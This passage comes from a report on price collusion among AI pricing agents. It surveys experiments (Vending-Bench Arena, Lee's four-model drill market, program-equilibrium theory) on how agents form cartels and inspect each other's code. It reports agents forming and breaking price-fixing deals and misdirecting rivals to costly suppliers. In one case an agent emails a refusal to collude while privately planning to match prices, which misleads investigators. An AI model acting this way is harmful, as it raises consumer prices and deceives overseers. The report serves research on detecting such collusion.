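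| With ethical concerns about using it | 81% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| With ethical concerns and possible penalties | 42% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Both models that refused the standard offer accepted the same channel when the description was neutral. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, show the same pattern. A company selling a tool that lets rival shops' agents talk is unlikely to advertise it as unfair, so a refusal in a safety test that spells out the harm is weak evidence that an agent would refuse the tool when a seller promotes it.

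An agent that accepted a tool did not always form an alliance. GPT-4.1 often chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner, which refused every invitation, so only 30 percent of GPT-4.1's offers produced a working channel.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested what four small open models do after they agree to collude. In the game Liar's Bar, pairs with a private channel challenged claims 31 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent without one, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Nearly three quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other.

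These are still games in which deception is part of play, and the losers are rival players rather than customers. An agent might reasonably see a tool offered by the game's designer as a legal move. That could explain why GPT-4.1 accepted the channel only about half the time when the offer didn't mention the designer. Most of the other models kept accepting it without that mention.

The goal also affected how some models behaved. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints in 14 percent of cases instead of 100 percent, though it still accepted the channel every time.

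### Price deals between vending machines

The start-up Andon Labs runs a longer and more realistic test called Vending-Bench Arena. Agents using different companies' models each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email each other, trade goods and send money. TechFeed reports that agents are scored only on their final bank balance. Andon Labs told the agents to do whatever it took to maximise that balance, so the test is a poor guide to how they would behave under more careful instructions.

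In a round published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, Opus 4.6 recruited all three into a cartel that would charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Inc. quotes a message in which it told a rival that it was already coordinating with GPT-5.2's business. Such a message makes joining look safer, because a seller risks less by raising its price if others have already agreed to. The rivals raised their prices, and Futurism reports that water reached $3. Opus 4.6 also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, which raised their costs while it cooperated with them on price.

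In the July round, the sellers were Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They knew their rivals were AI agents but not which models, and emailed each other under human names. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle when Sol proposed a minimum selling price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

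A one-cent cut can be very profitable because, as *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* notes, customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option. If the three sellers had split the customers equally at $2.15, each would have earned 65 cents on a third of the sales, or about 22 cents per bottle sold in the whole market. At $2.14, Sol could earn 64 cents on nearly every bottle. If breaking the deal reduced later profits to zero, the critical discount factor would be about 0.66, compared with 0.49 for three drill shops. A patient seller with a year of sales ahead could still meet that threshold, but the agents knew when the year would end, which in theory undermines the deal from the start.

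TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. Opus 5 also recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, but later proposed setting minimum prices and dividing up products.

It is harder to say whether any of this made the agents more money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, at $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to a separate test in which Opus 5 ran a machine without competitors. In the Arena, Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

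Newer models do not consistently collude more or less than older ones. Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, joined cartels less often than earlier Claude models. In June, Claude Fable 5 competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

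Fable 5 also showed how misleading a message record can be. According to NeuronFeed, it answered one invitation to join a cartel by writing "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while planning to match its competitors' prices. That plan appeared only in its private reasoning, so an investigator with only the emails would see a clear refusal, and one with only the prices would see a shop matching its rivals, which is usually legal.

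## Whether agents from different vendors collude less

The sellers in the Vending-Bench Arena ran on models from different companies, and they still agreed on minimum prices by email. Collusion is harder for agents that cannot write to each other, and a mix of vendors might prevent it. Keppo and colleagues suggest that antitrust policy could promote algorithmic diversity for this reason.

The drill market illustrates the argument for mixing vendors. To collude without messages, the four shops' agents need to settle on a common price and predict how rivals will respond to a price cut. Four copies of one model have an advantage at both tasks, because they tend to pick the same numbers and respond to price cuts in much the same way. Agents from different vendors will be less alike, so they should struggle with both tasks, and competition should bring the price down towards 1.33.

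Agents from different vendors do not necessarily collude less. Copies of one model may never settle on a shared price, and agents running different models may reach one by responding to each other's prices. Tools from different vendors may also run on the same model, in which case the shops' agents are less varied than they appear.

### Four models in one market

Lee tested the argument with the cheapest model from each of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Lee set reasoning, the working-out a model does before it answers, to the lowest level each provider allows. The agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave themselves two short notes. They could not communicate with each other, and Lee did not tell them which models ran the other shops.

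Lee tested 11 compositions of the four-shop market. Four used one model for all the shops, six used two models with two shops each, and one used a different model for every shop. Lee ran each composition 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and the results below come from the last 50 rounds. The buyers' index is 0 when consumer surplus equals its level at the monopoly price and 1 when it equals its level at the Nash price. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

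| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
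| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

GPT's score on the collusion index is negative even though its shops charged the highest average price in the experiment, because the index also falls when prices rise above the monopoly level. The shops charged 2.62 on average, far above the monopoly price of 2.05, so buyers did worse than they would have under a cartel. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, where each shop earns less than it would under competition. Four runs ended near the monopoly profit, and in two others the price fell below cost. The agents' plans included a rule to stay close to rivals' prices but no calculation of profit, so the market followed whichever shop had changed its price last.

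These shops never found a stable price, even though they all ran the same model. DeepSeek's shops found one in most runs, but half of their runs ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent undercuts, so running the same model doesn't guarantee collusion.

Agents that share a model can also settle on a price that lowers their own profits. Every Gemini agent in every run opened at 3.00. In four of the 20 Gemini-only runs, the shops stayed at that price and earned less than half of what they would have earned by competing. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

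Agents built on different models can find a common price quite easily. Claude agents always opened at $2.50, half a dollar below Gemini. When the two shared a market, prices settled in all 20 runs, with averages of $2.07 and $2.09, and the two models earned the same amount in 14 of those runs. They could start at different prices and still converge because they could see each other's prices and had time to adjust.

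### How firm the mixing effects are

Lee expected agents to collude less in mixed markets than in markets with a single model. The average index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model markets, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 38 percent of the time. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026) likewise found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

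The effect varied widely between the mixes included in the pooled figure. Lee compared each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the models in it. Relative to that average, mixing Gemini with Claude raised the index by 0.16, and mixing Gemini with DeepSeek raised it by 0.25. Mixing Claude with DeepSeek lowered it by 0.19, Claude with GPT by 0.36, and all four models by 0.38.

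To see whether such differences could be due to chance, Lee shuffled the runs between each mixed market and its single-model counterparts 20,000 times and counted how often a difference as large appeared. The differences for Gemini with Claude, Gemini with DeepSeek and the mix of all four were statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. But Lee tested seven mixed markets, and seven independent tests would have about a 30 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. After a standard correction for this, none of the differences was significant.

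The result for the mix of all four is the most reliable. The effect is still significant after the correction, though only barely, in a test that compares the ranks of the runs instead of their averages. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days, and the effect was almost the same in both. For Gemini with GPT, mixing lowered the index by 0.30 in one batch and raised it by 0.43 in the other, so that market provides no usable evidence either way.

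Even the firmest result doesn't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of including GPT. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT shops settled, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them. Gemini shops almost always settled among their own copies, but two GPT shops were enough to prevent this. GPT agents kept moving slightly towards their rivals' prices, the rivals treated each move as a signal and responded, and the exchange never ended. Mixtures of the other three models settled about as often as those models did alone. A fairer test of variety would first check that each of four different models settles among its own copies, then put all four in one market.

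Mixing looks better when judged by buyers' outcomes. Lee reports these outcomes but doesn't compare them in this way. The four single-model markets had an average price of 2.08 and an average buyers' index of 0.17, compared with 1.72 and 0.55 in the seven mixed markets. No mix left buyers noticeably worse off than the average of the single-model markets for the same models. However, the large gains, 0.3 to 0.8 on the buyers' index, all came in markets with GPT. Without GPT, the changes were −0.02, +0.03 and +0.20.

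Prices in GPT's own market were so high that almost any change would have helped its customers. Some of the gain also came from five runs, three with Claude and two with DeepSeek, in which prices fell below cost, and few owners would let that continue. So the experiment is better evidence that buyers gain from an erratic competitor than that they gain from variety itself, and a provider may well remove the erratic behaviour in its next model.

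Whether mixing vendors appears to lower prices also depends on the comparison. Gemini with DeepSeek has a higher collusion index than the average of the two single-model markets, but its average price is slightly lower, at 1.82 against 1.90, partly because Gemini shops no longer got stuck at 3.00. However, if two shops switched to Gemini in a town where all four use DeepSeek, Lee's figures suggest that the average drill price would rise from 1.51 to 1.82.

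### Why the shop that raises the price earns less

Gemini affects its rivals because it starts at a higher price than they do and also settles at a higher one. In the first 30 rounds, it actively adjusts its price and follows cheaper rivals down. After round 30, Gemini agents change their price in only 8 percent of rounds and Claude agents in 3 percent. When a rival newly undercuts them by at least a cent, they cut their own price in the next round only about one time in five, so the market price mostly stays where it was at round 30.

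Economists call a firm in this position a price leader. Lee cites a 1983 model by d'Aspremont and colleagues in which a group of leaders sets a high price and smaller rivals take it as given. The rivals earn more per unit than the leaders, because only the leaders hold back sales to support the price.

The same thing happened between Gemini and DeepSeek, whose shops charged 1.85 and 1.79 on average. At exactly those prices, the demand formula implies that each DeepSeek shop would get 25 percent of buyers and a profit of 0.197, while each Gemini shop would get 20 percent and a profit of 0.167. DeepSeek, the follower, would therefore earn about 18 percent more per shop than Gemini with a price six cents lower.

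The leader's pricing is reasonable, since its profit of 0.167 is still twice the competitive profit of 0.08, but a Gemini shop that matched the price of 1.79 would earn 0.187 if nobody responded. Lee points out that any shop in this market would earn more by pricing a few cents below its rivals, and that the more surprising result is how long the gap lasted. It lasted because the leader rarely responded.

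Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Lee says the same order appears in the market with all four models, but there Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek, with an index of 0.16 against 0.12. Gemini had 0.09, again the lowest of the three models that collude. GPT lost money to its rivals because it followed their prices with a delay, so its price tended to be too high just after they cut theirs and too low just after they raised them.

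The leaders tolerated small undercuts for 150 rounds or more, so the threat of a price war does not explain why their rivals kept prices high. Larger cuts might have provoked a stronger response, but Lee did not force any agent to try them. A seller with a simple undercutting program could perhaps have taken much more from the leaders than DeepSeek did.

### Whom to blame

Suppose a regulator investigates two shops that run Gemini and two that run DeepSeek. The Gemini shops kept the market price up but gained the least from it. The DeepSeek shops gained the most, but the regulator would see from their records that they charged less than their rivals, as competitors are supposed to. Lee argues that a regulator who looks for the firm that led the price will therefore find the one that profited least, while looking for the firm that profited most will turn up one that never raised its price.

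The owners' intent doesn't help much either. All four gave their agents the same instruction, and none chose to lead or follow. Those roles came from the models' tendencies, such as opening at 3.00.

A vendor could also miss the problem in its own tests. DeepSeek would look fairly harmless if tested only against copies of itself, with a collusion index of 0.24 and half the runs ending near competitive prices. In markets with two Gemini shops, however, DeepSeek shops reached 0.87, so most of their extra profit depended on another company's product.

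Owners who choose tools by profit will tend to choose the follower. If all four shops did this, they would have no leader, and prices would probably fall back towards those in the DeepSeek-only market. We don't know how many followers one leader can support, because Lee ran no markets with three shops on one model and one on another. The market with all four models had only one Gemini shop and ended near the competitive price in half its runs. That could be because one leader was too few, but GPT's presence may also explain it.

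### Different tools built on one model

Lee gave every agent the same instructions and the same data, so the vendors in the experiment differed only in the model they supplied. Real tool vendors also write their own instructions and choose what data the model receives, so two tools built on the same model can still differ.

Fish and colleagues tested a simple version of this case by pairing two GPT-4 agents and giving each a different one of their two prompt wordings. Both charged more than the competitive price, though the agent with the profit wording charged less than it did when facing a copy of itself. It still charged more than its rival and earned less, so two agents running the same model can become a price leader and a follower when their instructions differ.

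Rivals may even share a prompt. Fish and colleagues mention OpenAI's GPT Store, where users publish customised versions of ChatGPT, including some that help with pricing. Two sellers who picked the same one would have the same model and prompt without ever dealing with each other.

What a pricing tool shows its agent, and how often the agent revises its pricing, can matter even more than the tool's instructions. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market than the drill shops face. The sellers offer identical goods, the cheapest one gets every customer, and a tie splits the customers equally. When two agents chose a new price every round after reading the full record, including each other's prices, buyers kept only 15 percent of the value they could have had. Buyers kept 95 percent when both agents received a summary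 of their own results, could not see the rival's price, and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds.

Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the two-seller version of the drill market to find out which difference mattered. Asking the model for a set of probabilities instead of a single price left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the price increase, as did replacing the full record with a summary. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, but changing the data the model received had a large effect.

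Counting vendors is a poor way to measure variety among agents, because different vendors may use the same model. Counting models can also miss real differences, since two tools built on one model may behave less alike than two models inside the same tool.

Pairing different tools does not reliably produce competition either. Bichler and colleagues paired two different tools on Google's Gemini 3 Flash in the harsher market and let both see the rival's prices. After about 45 rounds, the sellers raised their prices to the highest level allowed. In the last 100 rounds, one charged that price every round, while the other matched it in two thirds of rounds and undercut it by one step in the rest. Together they earned 98 percent of the monopoly profit, and the one that undercut took 66 percent of the total. In markets with three sellers, mixtures of the same two tools ended near the competitive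 price, while four copies of a single tool held the highest price from round 74 on. Each setup was run only once, so the results show what can happen but give little evidence of how often.

Keppo and colleagues' results also suggest that the kind of difference between agents matters more than the number of differences. Prices stayed high when their agents used models of different sizes, but came close to competitive levels when a language model was mixed with a Q-learner. An agent might coordinate even more easily if it recognised its own model in a rival, but Lee's agents could see only prices.

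### What a test of stronger models would have to vary

Lee's ranking applies to four cheap models, run with minimal reasoning and one set of instructions in a simulated market where costs and customers never change. Lee expects the ranking to become outdated quickly but thinks the pattern of leaders, followers and destabilisers may last.

Results from other set-ups already disagree with the ranking. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive* (this is a different Lee), measured the collusion index in markets where every seller ran the same model:

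| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.79 with four sellers in Lee's experiment, although more sellers should make collusion harder. The two set-ups differed in several ways. Lee and Park showed agents only the previous round's prices, averaged results over two versions of the instructions, and measured profits over whole runs instead of the last 50 rounds. The three-seller figures also come from only six runs per model. Still, the scores differ too much to be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

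OpenAI's larger models behave quite differently from GPT-5 nano, so Lee's table is not a reliable guide to OpenAI's products as a whole. GPT-5 has a positive index in both columns. In Fish and colleagues' two-seller market, GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning charged 1.79 on average, between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92, and captured about 43 percent of the extra profit.

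Reasoning can also change which seller profits more. Bichler and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in two tools, one with the full record and one with a summary. Without reasoning, both sellers charged the highest price and split the profit equally. With medium reasoning, prices stayed nearly as high, but the seller with the full record took 96 percent of the profit. In a similar run with Gemini 3 Flash, the seller with the summary took 86 percent.

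A test of today's strongest models would therefore have to vary the model, its level of reasoning, the wording of the instructions, the data each agent sees and how often it reprices. It should include markets with one leader and three followers, and some in which a researcher forces a large price cut. Costs and demand should also change during the run, because Lee's agents mostly stopped changing their prices after 30 rounds. That works in a market that never changes, but it might fail if the wholesale price of drills rose.

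Testing every combination of models is impractical. Four models can fill four shops in 35 ways, of which Lee tested 11 using 176,000 model calls. With two versions of the instructions for each model, there are 330 combinations, and running each as many times as Lee did would take more than 5 million calls to models that cost far more to use. Researchers would do better to start with tools that compete in the same markets, but they would first need to know which tools the sellers use and which models those tools run on.

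## What happens when agents can inspect one another

A researcher has to ask the sellers or their vendors which models set a town's drill prices. That information would also be useful to the sellers' agents. In most of the pricing experiments described so far, agents saw only each other's prices and sometimes their messages, so they had to guess how a rival would respond to a price cut. An agent that could inspect its rival would have less to guess about.

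Transparency between agents comes in degrees. In the drill market, one shop's agent might see any of the following about another's.

| What the agent sees | What it can learn | Why this may mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the owner and vendor | Whose record to look up | The owner can change models overnight |
| Model family | Habits, such as Gemini's opening price of 3.00 | The owner's instructions can override them |
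| Instructions | The goal, and any rule about undercutting | The model may carry them out in unexpected ways |
| Code | For a simple program, its exact response to every price | The code may leave the decision to a language model |
| Reasoning | The plan behind the next price | The agent may not follow the plan |
| Past conduct | How the agent responded to earlier price cuts | It may act differently when more is at stake |

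The information an auditor could use to find collusion could also help rivals make collusion work. Suppose one shop's agent can verify that the other three shops' agents will charge 2.05 as long as it does, and 1.33 otherwise. It can then raise its price without risking its customers. A traveller's agent would like similar assurance that a hotel's agent will honour its promise of free cancellation. But a method for checking whether an agent will keep a promise to a customer works equally well on a promise to a cartel.

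### Programs that read each other

Messages alone can't hold a shop to an agreed price. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed how readable code can change that. In his set-up, each player hands a program to a computer, which runs them all. A program can read the others as text before it chooses a move. Each drill shop could submit this one:

*If all four programs are identical, charge 2.05. Otherwise, charge 1.33.*

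Assume the market opens for a single day, so no owner can punish another the next day. If all four owners submit this program, the texts match and each shop earns 0.20. Suppose one owner instead submits a program that charges 1.60, hoping to earn 0.355. The other three programs detect the mismatch and charge 1.33. Against that price, the owner's best choice is also 1.33, which earns 0.08. No owner gains by replacing the program, so the four programs form what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

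When shops can read each other's programs, rivals respond to a price cut in the same round, so even a shop that cares nothing about the future will hold the price. The critical discount factor therefore plays no role here.

Tennenholtz also proved, more generally, that programs like these can sustain any outcome in which every player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hurt it. In the drill market, that includes prices of 2.05, 1.60 and 1.33, so the owners still have to settle on one. They also have to submit exactly the same text, which four owners are unlikely to do unless they talk to each other or get the program from the same supplier.

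The scheme is fragile because it requires identical text. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other treat it as a different program. If two vendors wrote the same rule in different words, their customers' agents would undercut each other. The scheme therefore works much better among shops that all use the same tool than among shops that use different ones.

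### Proofs instead of identical text

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues removed this requirement in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their program, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. For example, two shops could each use a program that charges 2.05 if it can prove that the other will, and 1.33 if it can't.

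Each program waits for a proof about the other, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that they don't get stuck. In the argument below, *A* stands for "the first shop charges 2.05", *B* stands for "the second shop charges 2.05", and □ means "there is a proof that".

1. The two programs guarantee that □*B* leads to *A* and that □*A* leads to *B*.
2. A proof of "*A* and *B*" would contain a proof of each part. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, both parts are true.
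3. Löb's theorem states that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if *X* has a proof, then *X* is true", it can also prove *X*.
4. Put "*A* and *B*" in place of *X*. A proof of it exists, both programs find it, and both shops charge 2.05.

The argument depends only on what the programs do, so it holds even if their vendors wrote them in different programming languages. A rival also cannot take advantage of FairBot, because FairBot raises its price only after proving that the rival will do the same.

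FairBot also keeps the high price against a shop that charges 2.05 whatever happens, although it could earn more by undercutting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot undercuts a shop that never punishes undercutting but keeps the high price with one that does. In a market with many PrudentBots, an owner would have a reason to choose an agent that punishes price cuts.

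A real program can't search for proofs forever. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, showed that the result still holds when each program searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, if that limit is large enough. They call their version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". When they asked about 100 computer science students and academics what two DUPOCs would do, around 95 percent wrongly guessed that both would defect.

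They also studied a more trusting program, CUPOD, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two CUPODs defect against each other, through the same kind of self-fulfilling proof. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) have since settled that when the two types meet in their proof system, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. In the drill market, the trusting shop would lose its customers to the suspicious one, so owners who want high prices should prefer the suspicious program.

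Searching blindly through all possible proofs would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues note that two DUPOCs would finish in a fraction of a second if the first proof they tried was the right one. A company that supplied both shops, or an industry body, could send the proof along with the programs. DUPOC also cooperates only with programs it can analyse, which gives owners a reason to use clear code. Auditors want clear code too, so asking sellers to simplify their pricing programs could make collusion easier both to find and to arrange.

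Programs can also test each other by simulation. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer study programs that run their opponents' code to see what it does. Such a program treats two opponents the same way if they behave alike. If each program simulates the other simulating it, the simulation never ends. One remedy is for each program to cooperate without simulating, with a small probability, so that the simulation eventually stops.

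Sellers may also have private information that affects the price, such as their costs. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends program equilibrium to this case by letting programs also make disclosure conditional on the other player's program. A shop could reveal what it pays for drills only to a rival whose program would do the same.

None of this applies directly to a language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and no one can currently prove what price it will set in every situation. But a language model can write a short pricing program and leave the daily pricing to it. Rivals could then inspect the program while the vendor kept the model secret. They would still need to know that the program they read was the one setting the price. A marketplace that ran all the sellers' programs could confirm this, as could a secure chip that certified which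 program was running.

### How accurate recognition has to be

Agents will rarely see each other's full code, but they may see enough to make a good guess. To illustrate how good the guess must be, this report uses its own example, in which two sellers meet once. If both charge the high price, each earns 3, and if both charge the low price, each earns 1. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 5 and the other earns 0.

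Both sellers use a program that charges the high price if it takes the other for a copy of itself, and the low price otherwise. Each program recognises a copy as a copy, and a stranger as a stranger, with probability *q*. The two programs make their mistakes independently. When two copies meet, both recognise each other with probability *q*², and each earns 3. With probability *q*(1 − *q*), a seller fails to recognise a rival that has recognised it, and earns 5. The reverse mistake is equally likely and earns it 0. Both fail with probability (1 − *q*)², and each earns 1. On average a seller earns

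$$3q^2 + 5q(1-q) + (1-q)^2 = -q^2 + 3q + 1$$

A seller could instead switch to a program that always charges the low price. Its rival recognises the stranger with probability *q* and also charges the low price, so the seller earns 1. Otherwise the rival charges the high price and the seller earns 5, which gives an average of *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. No other replacement does better, because the rival treats every stranger alike and the low price always earns more against a given response. Mutual high pricing is therefore stable when

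$$-q^2 + 3q + 1 \geq 5 - 4q$$

which holds from *q* = (7 − √33)/2, or about 0.63.

| Accuracy *q* | Average profit with the copy program | Average profit from always undercutting | Both charge the high price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.25 | 3.00 | 25% |
| 0.63 | 2.49 | 2.48 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 2.76 | 1.80 | 64% |
| 0.90 | 2.89 | 1.40 | 81% |
| 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

An accuracy of 0.63 is not much better than a coin toss. Near that level, though, the sellers' mistakes keep prices down, and both charge the high price in only about 40 percent of meetings. Mutual low pricing is also stable at every level of accuracy, so good recognition makes collusion possible but doesn't guarantee it.

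The example assumes that no other program is disguised as a copy. If an undercutting program passes for a copy with probability *f*, it earns an average of 5*f* + (1 − *f*), or 1 + 4*f*. Even if true copies always recognise each other and earn 3, undercutting earns more once *f* is above one half. A cartel that relies on recognition therefore depends on its members being hard to imitate.

Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other player observes, inspection leaves the stable outcomes of the original game unchanged. Testing an agent from outside has this weakness, because the agent can behave differently in any situation the test leaves out. Knowing the agent's model family has it too, because a shop's owner can tell the agent to undercut by a cent without changing the model. In a repeated market,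 however, knowing the model family may help rivals guess which price the agent will settle on.

A similarity score can be enough for agents to cooperate if it reflects how they decide. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that see only one number, a noisy measure of how different their decision rules are. The number might come from a mediator or from the agents' shared code base. In one example, put in pricing terms, each program charges the high price if the measured difference is at most its own threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two programs' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both programs always charge the high price and earn 3 each.

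A player that lowers its threshold to 0.9 will defect 20 percent of the time, but the gap of 0.1 also makes its opponent defect 10 percent of the time. With the payoffs in that example, the player's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. However, agents that started from random points generally learned to defect. Agents reached partial cooperation only after the researchers had first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves.

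### How cooperation changes with transparency

Duclaux and colleagues directly varied how much information programs receive about their opponents in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate, which stands for collusion, and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other loses 1. Players choose among eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, one that always cooperates and one that always defects. Each program receives probabilities for which program it faces.

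The researchers measured transparency on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. They compared information about how programs behave with information about how similar their code is, and varied how cautious the programs were. At a caution level of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80 percent probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. For each combination, the researchers calculated the stable outcomes and simulated populations in which the more profitable programs spread.

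Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With behavioural information and a caution level of 0.8, every stable outcome was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative outcome became possible and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural information and 0.07 for information about code. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency to cooperate. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, though they cycled in a few narrow ranges.

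The worked example gives a threshold of similar size. If copies and strangers are equally common, an accuracy of 0.63 removes only about 5 percent of a program's uncertainty about which it faces. The two cases have different payoffs and programs, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but incautious agents need very little information in both.

The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues chose. The outcomes of some pairings also depend on the assumed answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the other answer, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. The results are best read as a warning that small increases in what agents can see may have no effect at first and then a large one. A marketplace that reveals a little more about its sellers' agents each year might not notice that it is approaching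 a threshold.

### Language models that read each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do what this theory requires. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in the test, was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent of the time after the researchers removed the comments and scrambled every name in the code.

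This is well above the 0.63 in the worked example, but one figure is for recognising a cooperative strategy and the other is for recognising a copy. The 239 strategies also weren't written to fool a reader, so a program that an undercutting seller had written to look harmless would be a harder test.

The researchers then had agents, all running on Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game had ten stages, and at every stage the agents wrote new programs, which played ten rounds. A program could read its opponent's current code while it ran, and an agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where that helped. Each pairing ran ten times.

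The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, and many settled on versions of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Once the agents had a record of each other's conduct, they had less need to read code while playing. For shops that reprice every day, access to code may therefore matter mainly at the start or when a new seller arrives. It matters more between agents that meet only once, because they have no such record.

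Openness did not always lead to cooperation. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner calculated which types of agent would spread in a larger population, both all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's, the agents that simply maximised their score took over. Every agent used the same model, so the study can't show whether models from different vendors would understand each other equally well.

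### When published prices helped sellers

This kind of openness caused problems in markets long before AI agents. Danish producers of ready-mixed concrete used to compete by giving customers secret discounts. The Danish competition authority saw the discounts as a sign of weak competition and decided in 1993 to publish individual firms' prices for two grades of concrete in three regions. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices of those grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year.

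"Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case" finds little evidence that a building boom or a lack of production capacity explains the increase in Danish concrete prices. Prices around Aarhus had risen and moved closer together in early 1994, so a supplement to the article compares unemployment among construction workers there with the national figures. It argues that local demand did not explain the change. The article favors the explanation that publishing the firms' prices let them compete less hard. That fits the theory of collusion, since rivals can't punish a discount they don't see.

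US airlines went further by publishing fares they were not yet charging. In 1992 the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the company that distributed their fares to travel agents' computers. It alleged that an airline would post a fare increase that started on a future date, wait to see whether its rivals posted the same increase, and withdraw or change its own if they did not. Nobody could buy a ticket at the new fare before that date, so the airline lost almost nothing by proposing an increase, unlike a drill shop that raises its price first. The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted limits on announcing fares in advance.

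The Danish concrete producers could see their rivals' past prices, and the airlines could see planned ones. Pricing programs that rivals can read would show both. They could also bind sellers to their plans, which the Danish price lists and the airlines' postings did not do.

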